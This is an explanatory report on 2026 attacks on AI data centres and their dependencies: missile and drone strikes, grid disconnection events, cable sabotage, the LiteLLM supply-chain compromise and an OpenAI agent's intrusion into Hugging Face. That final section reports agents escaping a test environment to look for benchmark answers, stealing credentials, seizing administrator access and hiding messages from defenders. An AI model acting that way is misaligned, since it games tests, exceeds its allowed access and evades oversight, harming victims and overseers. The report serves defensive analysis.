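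Iran said the July attack was retaliation for US strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, as w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported. It also said it attacked because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon holds part of the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, but the contract does not show what the Bahrain site was running.

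Satellite images later supported part of the claim. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* that Bloomberg found damage at two Amazon sites in European Space Agency images, although the images did not show how severe it was. Goldman describes the damage visible from space as extensive. The missiles therefore hit Amazon property, but the claim that they destroyed it still rests mainly on Iran's account.

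The July strike had no apparent effect on Amazon's services, because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. The Bahrain region had been offline since April.

Totals for the war depend on what is counted. Drecksler calls the July attack the fourth strike on cloud infrastructure since February. Goldman, writing in August, counts at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked between them. A drone can damage a building without hitting it directly, and a building can be attacked twice, so counts of strikes, buildings and failed availability zones will differ.

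### What Amazon could not recover

Amazon announced on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, that some of its customers' data was permanently lost. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company's two updates. Amazon could not restore resources and data held only in mec1-az2, the UAE zone where the fire broke out on 1 March, or anything held only in its Bahrain region.

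The word "only" matters here. Consider three businesses, none of which moved its data in time:

- A clinic in Dubai kept its records in mec1-az2 and nowhere else. It has lost them.
- A shop kept one copy in mec1-az2 and another in mec1-az1. It may still get its records back, because Amazon was continuing work on the other two UAE zones.
- A firm in Bahrain kept copies in several of the Bahrain zones but none abroad. It has lost everything, although it had protected itself against the failure of any one zone.

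Amazon said that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". Some of its services automatically copy data across zones, and those copies are useful as long as enough zones survive.

Amazon has not published how much data it lost or how many customers were affected. Most customers in Bahrain had moved before the second zone failed, as Amazon had been recommending since March, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel. Those customers had an interruption, while customers who stayed and kept no outside copy lost their data permanently. Customers probably saved far more data by moving in the month between the two Bahrain failures than Amazon did through repairs, since Amazon says it tried every option for recovering the remaining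 data and failed.

Restoring the buildings will take longer. In September, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised an update "in the coming months". For Bahrain, it promised only a further update in early 2027, so that region will have been offline for at least eight months.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia bombed a series of Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications sites in September and early October. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site, lists many of them, along with the reasons that Russia's Defence Ministry gave:

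| When | Site | Russia's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| September | De Novo, Kyiv | Processed intelligence for the armed forces |
| September | New-Telco | Exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's Defence Ministry |
| September | United DC | Carried foreign communications for the intelligence services |
| Late September | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Supplied the armed forces with fast internet |
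| Early October | UkrSibbank, Kyiv | Collected, processed and stored intelligence |

Russia also hit the Parkovy telecommunications centre and an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar in the last days of September. Several internet and hosting companies then had trouble providing service. Mehr News' *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* (2026), an Iranian summary of an article in Time magazine, says the late September strikes disrupted television broadcasts and internet access.

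The stated reasons come from the ministry itself. A company that exchanges internet traffic carries it for everyone, so it may well carry some for the army, but that does not show how much the army depended on it. Whether such use makes a site a lawful target is a separate question.

The best account of a single strike comes from Oleksandr Olshansky, president of the hosting company MiroHost, whose Kyiv data centre was destroyed on 23 September. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed him in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* Olshansky drove to the site after a phone call and found a column of black smoke, fire engines and a police cordon. The staff had been sheltering elsewhere.

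The attack affected only about one in 20 MiroHost customers. The company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Amazon's Bahrain region and MiroHost's building both went out of service, but the effects on customers differed greatly, so pictures of a burning data centre don't reliably show how large an outage is.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

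Ukraine retaliated in October. Its main target was Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine along with taxis, payments, maps, food delivery and a cloud service. Drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres in four days.

The first was at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow, on Thursday 8 October. Yandex's cloud service reported power problems in one availability zone from about 1:31 a.m. and advised customers to move some services elsewhere. The company did not mention drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Independent researchers identified the burning site from public evidence. Outage monitors showed no widespread failure of Yandex's main consumer services at the time.

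Yandex's data centre at Sasovo stands in the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russian arms companies and that Britain sanctioned in 2024. It was unclear from early reports whether the drones were aimed at the factory, the data centre or both. The attacks that followed make it less likely that the data centre was hit by accident.

On Friday drones hit Yandex's site in the Kaluga region and disabled part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives the site's power capacity as 63 megawatts and calls it the country's largest, while Yandex says its largest is Sasovo. On Sunday 11 October a third attack hit the city of Vladimir. Boston 25 News reported that Yandex openly blamed drones this time and said operations at the site had stopped completely.

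After the Vladimir strike, taxi bookings and banking services failed across much of Russia and in three neighbouring countries (Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan), according to the independent Russian news outlet Astra. Yandex had practised for an accident that disabled one of its data centres, but not for the loss of three in quick succession, according to an Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

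That report describes lasting disruption to cloud storage, banking, online shopping, maps and taxi services. Yandex's voice assistant, Alisa, and AI chatbots were also affected. Some commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings. Two of the three Yandex sites were still off in mid-October, according to Oleg Shakirov, a researcher quoted in mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026). Most experts expected repairs to take months or years. These are outside estimates, since Yandex has said little about what broke. Shakirov said that nobody really knew the extent of the damage.

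Ukraine next used drones to attack a large data centre in Russia's Saratov region on Wednesday 14 October. The site belongs to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. A senior executive said the attack had not affected the bank's operations. That may be true even if the damage was serious, because the site was under construction, according to Mint (2026), and an unfinished data centre runs few services. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presented the strike as a blow to Russia's future in AI.

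In October, Ukraine also hit a data centre of VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Its owner gave few details, and the strike's effects are difficult to separate from the wider failures of the same weeks.

Ukraine struck the data centres partly for military reasons and partly in retaliation. The mitk.am report says the strikes were meant to disrupt services for military planning and communications. It also quotes an unnamed senior official with knowledge of the operation, who said Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could play this game. Retaliation for what Russia had done in Kyiv would be enough to explain the choice of data centres, even if Yandex had done nothing for the Russian army.

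### Damage to AI supercomputers

The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers built with Nvidia A100 chips, according to Mint. Stokel-Walker says the strikes damaged infrastructure used for AI. Neither statement establishes that the strikes destroyed any supercomputer, at Sasovo or elsewhere, and Yandex has not published a list of its losses.

The failure of Alisa and the chatbots does not settle whether the hardware was damaged either, because they would stop as soon as their machines lost power or a network connection. A supercomputer used for training could be offline for the same reason and restart undamaged when the power returns, or water could have ruined it. Outside observers could not tell which for weeks.

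The difference matters more to Russia than to most countries. Shakirov expects replacements to be hard to find because Russia imports most of the equipment, sanctions restrict its purchases, and worldwide demand is high. A company elsewhere that lost a few thousand A100s could buy newer chips. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads an internet freedom group, said that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". That is plausible if the chips are gone, but nobody outside Yandex has measured the damage. Mint's more cautious judgement, that the long-term effect is uncertain, fits the evidence better.

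### The claim that Russian bots went silent

Soon after the Yandex strikes, users of the social network X reported seeing much less activity from automated accounts. Within days the story had become a headline, *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026). The story is appealing because it would mean that drones aimed at a data centre had also stopped a propaganda campaign abroad.

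Testing the claim requires traffic data rather than users' impressions, because people who have just heard that Russian servers are burning will notice quiet days more than noisy ones. "Bot traffic" can also mean either posts from fake accounts or visits to websites by automated programs, such as the crawlers that search engines use to index pages. An outage at Yandex would reduce visits from its crawler but would not stop fake accounts from posting.

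One test of the claim would be to count hourly posts from accounts that researchers had identified as Russian bots before 8 October, for some weeks before and after the strikes, and compare them with posts from bots run from other countries. A sharp fall at about 1:31 a.m. on 8 October, another on 11 October and a recovery as Yandex restored its services would be good evidence for the claim. A slow decline that began a week earlier would suggest another cause, such as X deleting accounts.

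One reason to expect a smaller effect than the headline suggests is that Russia blocks X. Anyone who runs fake accounts from Russia has to route the posts through machines abroad, and may keep the whole operation there. Some operators could still have rented servers from Yandex. Without a count, the claim is a rumour and should not be listed among the strikes' achievements.

### The Dnipro strike of 2 December

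Russia attacked another Ukrainian data centre, in the city of Dnipro, on the night of 2 December. Its Defence Ministry said the centre gave the Ukrainian armed forces communications and fast internet for processing intelligence and satellite images. The ministry said the same wave of drones hit warehouses in Odesa and Pryluky, a gas distribution site, a locomotive and a cargo ship.

Accounts of the result differ even within the Russian press. *ВС РФ разнесли дата-центр ВСУ, сухогруз и военный эшелон* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru, says that the strike put the centre out of action. The ministry's statement, as reproduced in Осколкова's *Российские дроны атаковали ЦОД и логистические центры на Украине* (2026), mentions strikes on such sites but does not claim that this one was disabled. CNews wrote about the same strike that the extent of the damage was undisclosed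 and that it was unknown whether the centre could be repaired.

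## Electricity, cooling and cables as points of attack

When firefighters cut the power to Amazon's burning site in the UAE, servers that the drone had not hit stopped too. An attacker can cause the same kind of outage by cutting off a site's electricity, cooling or network connection, without entering the building or damaging any chips.

### What one site needs

Project Rainier, the 751-megawatt site in Indiana, uses an estimated 458,000 litres of cooling water, according to Help Net Security. The OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts.

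The water estimate comes without a time period, so it does not show how fast the site consumes water. It does help to show how little time there is if cooling stops. Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and warming a litre of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,186 joules. If all 751 megawatts went into that much water and no heat escaped, the temperature would rise by

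751,000,000 / (458,000 × 4,186) ≈ 0.4 °C per second

The water would heat from 20 to 60 degrees in under two minutes. Chips normally slow down or shut down before they burn, so a cooling failure is more likely to cause an outage than to destroy hardware.

The pumps and fans that remove heat also run on electricity. A site with backup power for its servers but not its pumps will soon have to shut down anyway. *AI Sovereignty* makes a similar point about countries, where a shortage of electricity or water can leave a large stock of chips idle. An attacker can therefore target whichever input is scarcest or least protected.

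### Minutes on batteries, years for a transformer

When the power fails, a data centre switches at once to batteries, then to diesel generators. The batteries only need to last through a brief disturbance or until the generators start, according to *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Operators commonly install enough battery capacity for several minutes.

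The Uptime Institute, whose ratings many operators use, asks for at least 12 hours of generator fuel on site. Beyond that, a very large site depends on deliveries. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running 751 megawatts entirely on diesel would take about 4.5 million litres a day, or well over a hundred tanker loads. Generators suit an outage of hours or a few days, but a site of this size would struggle to run on them for months.

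If an attacker destroyed a data centre's main transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming supply, the operator might wait more than a year for replacements. Manufacturers build large transformers to order for a particular site, from special steel, in a small number of factories. The finished unit can weigh hundreds of tonnes and may need a special railway wagon. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive. An operator with a compatible spare can avoid most of that wait, but a spare from another site may have the wrong voltage or size.

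### When data centres leave the grid together

Large data centres also endanger the grid that supplies them. Generation has to match consumption from second to second. If many customers disconnect at once, generation exceeds consumption and the grid's frequency rises above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but NERC notes that they had not planned for losing so many customers at once.

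On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and the line's automatic controls tried three times from each end to reconnect it. Nearby customers experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load dropped off the grid, although the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it.

The data centres had disconnected themselves. Many had controls that counted voltage dips. A typical setting moved the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid at that point and did not return for hours.

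The setting made sense for each owner, because repeated dips can be the start of a longer failure. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate data-centre loads at 25 to 30 substations. But most of the lost load responded to the same fault in the same way, so for the grid this was a common-cause failure. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, which was not dangerous, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that normally supports it.

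A similar loss followed in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts it at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest loss so far came on 22 July 2026. A conductor pulled free from a line in Northern Virginia, apparently because workers had not tightened some bolts correctly and the joint overheated. About 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. Dominion's load fell 22 percent within about a minute, from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts.

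This time the data centres disconnected in two waves. The first, of 2,970 megawatts, pushed up the voltage, which led another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the total because the figures are preliminary.) PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and customers reconnected within half an hour. The second wave is more worrying because it shows that when one group of data centres disconnects, it can cause another to do the same. If the voltage or frequency rose far enough, power stations could also disconnect to protect themselves, turning the surplus of power into a shortage.

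No attacker caused any of these events. They show that a small, ordinary fault can cause one, which is a concern for anyone defending the grid against deliberate faults. They do not show how easily an attacker could do the same, since that would depend on the state of the grid and the settings at dozens of sites.

Data centres can disturb the grid even while they stay connected. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute and pause at the same time, so their demand for power can swing sharply. NERC has called this a "high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

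### New rules for staying connected

In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, after asking grid companies how they handled computing loads and finding that they generally lacked adequate procedures. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven steps, including better models of how data centres respond to faults, tests before a site opens, recording equipment and direct communication between grid operators and data centres. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the steps were voluntary.

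On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The first set covers data and connection requirements. It omits the rule most relevant to the Virginia events, which would set how large a disturbance a data centre must "ride through" without disconnecting. NERC expects to add that rule in 2027. NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

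PJM's proposal would move faster. It would set ride-through rules from 16 January 2027 for computing loads of 50 megawatts or more and give existing sites a year to comply. PJM (2026) says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event had data centres followed them. That seems likely, but the threshold may leave a gap. The individual loads that disconnected in 2024 ranged from 2 to 85 megawatts and averaged 25 (1,500 megawatts across 60 loads). Some belonged to larger sites that the rule would cover, but a group of smaller data centres with identical settings could still disconnect at the same time.

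Owners also have a reason to resist strict rules. A data centre that stays connected during a disturbance helps the grid but puts its own equipment at some risk. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks owners protect themselves too much and disconnect too early.

### Arson against Berlin's power supply

On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned several high-voltage cables near a power station in southwest Berlin. About 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses lost electricity. Many homes also lost heating in freezing weather, and mobile phone networks failed in some districts, as CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism* reported. Engineers had to replace underground cables in frozen soil, and the grid operator expected some customers to wait until 8 January for power.

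The Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a far-left group, claimed responsibility in a letter that the police considered credible. The group described the attack as a protest against fossil fuels and the growing electricity demand of AI data centres, which it blamed for climate change and mass surveillance. hirado.hu's *Továbbra sincs áram több tízezer háztartásban a német fővárosban* (2026) reports that the group said it was targeting the fossil fuel industry and not trying to cause blackouts. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that it had chosen wealthy neighbourhoods to "cut the juice to the ruling class".

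Federal prosecutors took over the case and are investigating suspected sabotage, arson and membership of a terrorist organisation. By July, investigators had apparently identified suspects, according to *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026).

An earlier attack, in September 2025, hit power pylons in southeast Berlin and cut off electricity to about 50,000 households. TRT World's *Suspected far-left extremist arson plunges parts of Berlin into darkness* notes that local media compared it with the Vulkangruppe's 2024 attack on the power supply of Tesla's factory outside the city. An anonymous letter about the September attack named the technology park at Adlershof as the target and accused companies there of working for the arms industry.

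The attacks did not stop with the January blackout, and they were not confined to Berlin:

- In June 2026 an arson attack on a substation caused a blackout in Reutlingen, in southern Germany, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Anschläge auf die Stromversorgung in Deutschland* (2026).
- In September police investigated a fire at another Berlin substation, as reported in Reuters' *Berlin police probe substation fire amid series of attacks on grid* (2026).
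- On 5 October a suspected arson attack cut the power in the Marzahn district of Berlin. A previously unknown group, Kinder des Zorns (Children of Wrath), claimed it in a letter critical of capitalism, according to Steinmüller (2026), in *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin*.

AI was thus one of several stated motives, and residents suffered most. Cutting a city's power cables is a poor way to stop AI because data centres have batteries and generators, which most homes lack. But the attacks show how few cables some districts depend on. After the January attack, Holger Lösch of the German industry federation BDI argued that disclosure rules should not let attackers find such weak points in public data. Hiding maps would not stop attackers who can find the cables themselves.

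### Broken cables at sea

Optical cables on the seabed carry almost all internet traffic between continents. In November 2024, two cables in the Baltic Sea broke within about a day of each other, one between Finland and Germany and the other between Sweden and Lithuania. Suspicion fell on a Chinese cargo ship, the Yi Peng 3, that had passed over both. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that nobody believed the cables had been cut by accident, but in April 2025 Sweden's accident investigators reported that they could not establish whether the damage was deliberate.

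On 25 December 2024, a power cable and several data cables linking Finland to Estonia and other nearby countries failed. Finland seized the tanker Eagle S and prosecuted its captain and two officers, who denied causing the damage on purpose. In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction over damage outside Finnish territorial waters, so it did not settle whether the damage was intentional.

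Accidents damage undersea cables often enough to make sabotage hard to prove. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts roughly 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide, most of them caused by fishing and anchors. A ship's crew can break a cable deliberately by dragging an anchor and call it an accident. Several breaks close together along one ship's route are more suspicious than a single break, but bad weather or one accidentally dragged anchor can also cause several.

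A broken cable usually slows cloud services rather than stopping them, because traffic can take another route. When cables in the Red Sea failed in September 2025, Microsoft warned Azure customers of delays on traffic through the Middle East and rerouted it. An island with two or three cables has far fewer alternative routes. Cutting cables has little effect on training if the chips and data are at the same site, but a loss of power stops it.

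### Intruders in industrial control systems

Industrial control systems, which often include small computers called programmable logic controllers, control pumps, cooling plants and electrical switches. An intruder who takes over these systems can interrupt power or cooling without going near the site.

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. China denies involvement. The warning is good evidence that the group had access, since it came from investigations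 of real intrusions, but the agencies inferred the purpose.

A few months earlier, American agencies had reported that hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards were breaking into water utilities' controllers, some of which were connected to the internet with default passwords. Neither warning was mainly about AI, but a data centre that buys its water and electricity from a utility also depends on the utility's security.

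### The claim that $20,000 could stop a $2 billion site

Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they describe visiting an AI data centre with former special forces operators. They conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for more than six months.

The figures come from very few people. One former operator said that destroying a key component could cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." The report redacts the method, as TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also notes. The redaction is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the cost or the chance of success. The budget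 also does not appear to account for training, reconnaissance or the risk of capture.

Comparing $20,000 with $2 billion also exaggerates the damage, because the attack would idle the site without destroying most of it. If the site loses its value evenly over five years, six months of idleness would cost about $200 million in lost value, plus lost business and repairs. This is still thousands of times the claimed cost of the attack.

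The 2026 strikes make the repair estimate more believable, since Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE more than six months after the first drones hit. They give weaker support to the estimated price of an attack. Iran was a state at war that launched thousands of missiles and drones, and counting only the few that got through omits the cost of the rest. Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, so their price estimate applies to a site without those additions.

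They also warn that China could slow repairs by delaying exports of transformers, generators and other parts, many of which are already on back-order for years. The dependence is real. They would treat longer delivery times as a sign that China was diverting parts to its own data centres, but this is a weak test for sabotage because strong demand or shipping problems could also cause the delays. They concede that buyers would probably blame those instead.

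## Break-ins through shared software and cloud services

Attackers can also break into a data centre's computers through software that its operators and customers install. In a supply-chain attack, they compromise a component, supplier or update that many victims use, and the victims then install the malicious code themselves.

### How trust spreads from one package to the next

Most programs consist largely of other people's code. Someone writing a chatbot in Python, the most common programming language for AI, downloads packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library that anyone can upload to. Each package can require others, which the installer also downloads, so a developer who chooses ten packages may end up with 200. All of them run with the chatbot's permissions, so any of them can read the passwords that the chatbot can.

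Suppose attackers have a 0.1 percent chance of compromising any given package in a year. If the 200 chances are independent, the probability that they compromise at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

In practice, the chances of different packages being corrupted are linked. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes attackers stealing passwords from developers who install one corrupted package, then using the passwords to corrupt the packages those developers publish.

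Developers who use containers also trust other people's code. A container image is a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and developers usually start from one that someone else has published. If that image contains malicious code, so does everything they build on it.

### Models, datasets and agents

Opening some AI model files can run code. PyTorch traditionally saved models in Python's "pickle" format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include commands. In April 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that they had uploaded such a model to Hugging Face, run their own code on its servers and gained access that could have exposed other customers' models. A safer format, safetensors, holds only the model's numbers and a description of their layout. Since 2025, PyTorch has refused by default to run most commands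 in pickle files. Some models still need custom code from their publisher, and users must decide whether to trust it.

Datasets carry a similar risk. AI companies automatically process large numbers of files from outsiders, sometimes on machines that hold passwords for other internal systems. A flaw in the software that reads a dataset can let an attacker into the company's network.

AI agents need credentials to be useful. A coding agent may hold credentials for a company's source code and cloud account, and it may install software packages without asking anyone. An attacker who corrupts one of those packages can steal the agent's credentials.

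### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one common format. Developers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Attackers have reason to corrupt it because a program that uses several AI providers has to hold a secret key for each.

The attackers, who call themselves TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through other companies' software. Datadog Security Labs traces their campaign through Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, then through the JavaScript package library npm and the security company Checkmarx. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build system, the automated process that tests and publishes new versions. They had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so the build system fetched a corrupted one. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*,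 explain that every step of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The corrupted scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, were describing their understanding a few days after the attack, while the outside investigation was still under way.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, followed by a second 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. They did not change the main copy of the source code on GitHub, so a developer who read it would have found nothing wrong. The malicious code in the first version ran only when a program loaded the part of LiteLLM that contained it. With the second version, installing the package was enough, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious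 litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

The code collected cloud passwords, database passwords and login keys, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. It could also spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. It noticed the malware because a bug made the program start more and more copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the attack might well have lasted longer. Hundreds of automated accounts then spammed the public discussion on GitHub, and the owner's account closed the discussion, so FutureSearch suspected that the attackers controlled that account too.

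LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload until it blocked them. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the package repository, and because FutureSearch discovered the attack more than an hour after the first upload.

Users downloaded the two malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would have produced roughly 258,000 installs in that period, so about 46 percent of installs fetched a malicious version. Those users had set their installers to take the latest release. The number of victims is unknown, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day, and one download may expose many people's secrets.

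Some of the people at risk had never chosen LiteLLM, which warned that agent frameworks and other AI tools might have installed it for them. Customers of its hosted service were safe, and so were users of its official container image, which specified exact versions of its components. Anyone who had installed a malicious version had to replace every password and key on the machine, because deleting the package would not stop the attackers from using any they had already copied.

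Three days later, the same campaign corrupted telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI blocked the package after 3 hours and 42 minutes. LiteLLM paused its releases and published a clean version from a rebuilt system on 30 March.

### Four and a half days of intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals. According to OpenAI (2026), the models guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and were looking for them. In a timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face also concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat.

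Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an AI agent system that the company had not yet identified. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. This let it run its own code on a Hugging Face machine, where it collected credentials that gave it access to other internal systems.

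The agent's access then grew quickly over a weekend. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian technology company noze, the agent stole the credential of a shared account late on Saturday 11 July. Someone had mistakenly given that account administrator rights over several groups of machines. According to OpenAI's later report, as summarised by Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five datasets containing answers to cybersecurity tests.

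Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and its published software matched the recorded originals. It later concluded that the agent had taken no customer data. These findings come mainly from Hugging Face itself, which knows its systems best but also has an interest in protecting its reputation.

noze reports that the agent gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code and submitted a proposed change to see how the build system would respond. The company's review found no unauthorised changes. This access was more dangerous than the theft because an attacker who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users could have tried to corrupt its software or plant a backdoor in a popular model, and the damage would have spread with each download.

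The agent seems to have avoided causing damage. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's writers, said the agent used a setting that only simulates the result whenever it sent a destructive command to the cloud service. This is weak evidence of good intentions, because simulating commands is also a quiet way to learn what an account is allowed to do.

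### How Hugging Face detected the agent

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the attack. According to noze, though, several security tools raised alerts while the agent was active, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. The last recorded action came on Monday 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

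The agent also hid its messages among ordinary traffic by passing data through public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, so blocking known malicious addresses would not have stopped it.

There may have been an earlier chance to catch the agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent odd files to its servers from 13 May. Researchers who reviewed this evidence saw no sign of a break-in at that time. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity from the July attack only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

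### Why commercial models refused to help

The investigators had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first gave the agent's commands and attack code to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which they could use only through Anthropic's service. The models refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator studying an attack from an attacker preparing one, because both would submit the same material.

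Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This kept the logs, which contained stolen passwords, inside the company. The model helped decode the agent's hidden messages. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the agent had taken, according to noze, and decoding the messages revealed the rest. The analysis took hours, whereas Hugging Face says it would usually have taken days.

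Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before an attack happens, but it does not conclude that companies should remove safeguards from their models. If a model helped anyone who claimed to be responding to an attack, attackers would make the same claim. A provider can instead check an organisation's identity in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme of this kind after the attack. But a company that relies on a provider's model and has not applied beforehand may lose time during an attack.

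Cleaning up was also harder than after an ordinary break-in, because the agent had left test code across the company's systems that looked like real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the training organisation SANS and co-author of a review of the incident, writes that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell the test code from real rootkits.

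### What the attack shows about AI's abilities

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, most of which failed. The agent took 7,677 of these actions on 11 July alone, or one every 11 seconds. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that the agent took 13 hours to gain administrator rights. This presumably counts from when it entered Hugging Face's own systems, since its first recorded action anywhere was on 9 July.

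Persistence and speed mattered as much as skill. A human attacker who fails several times may give up or take a break, while an agent can keep trying until it finds a mistake, such as an account with too many permissions. The agent did need skill to find previously unknown flaws. Ordinary users of OpenAI's models would have had more trouble doing this, because OpenAI had switched off for this agent the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. Those filters would not stop someone who had stolen a model's weights or could download a similarly capable model.

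### Isolation between customers on shared chips

The agent launched part of its attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had mistakenly left open to the internet without protection. According to Forlini, Hugging Face later clarified that the agent had not broken into Modal's own infrastructure. The barriers between that customer and the others apparently held.

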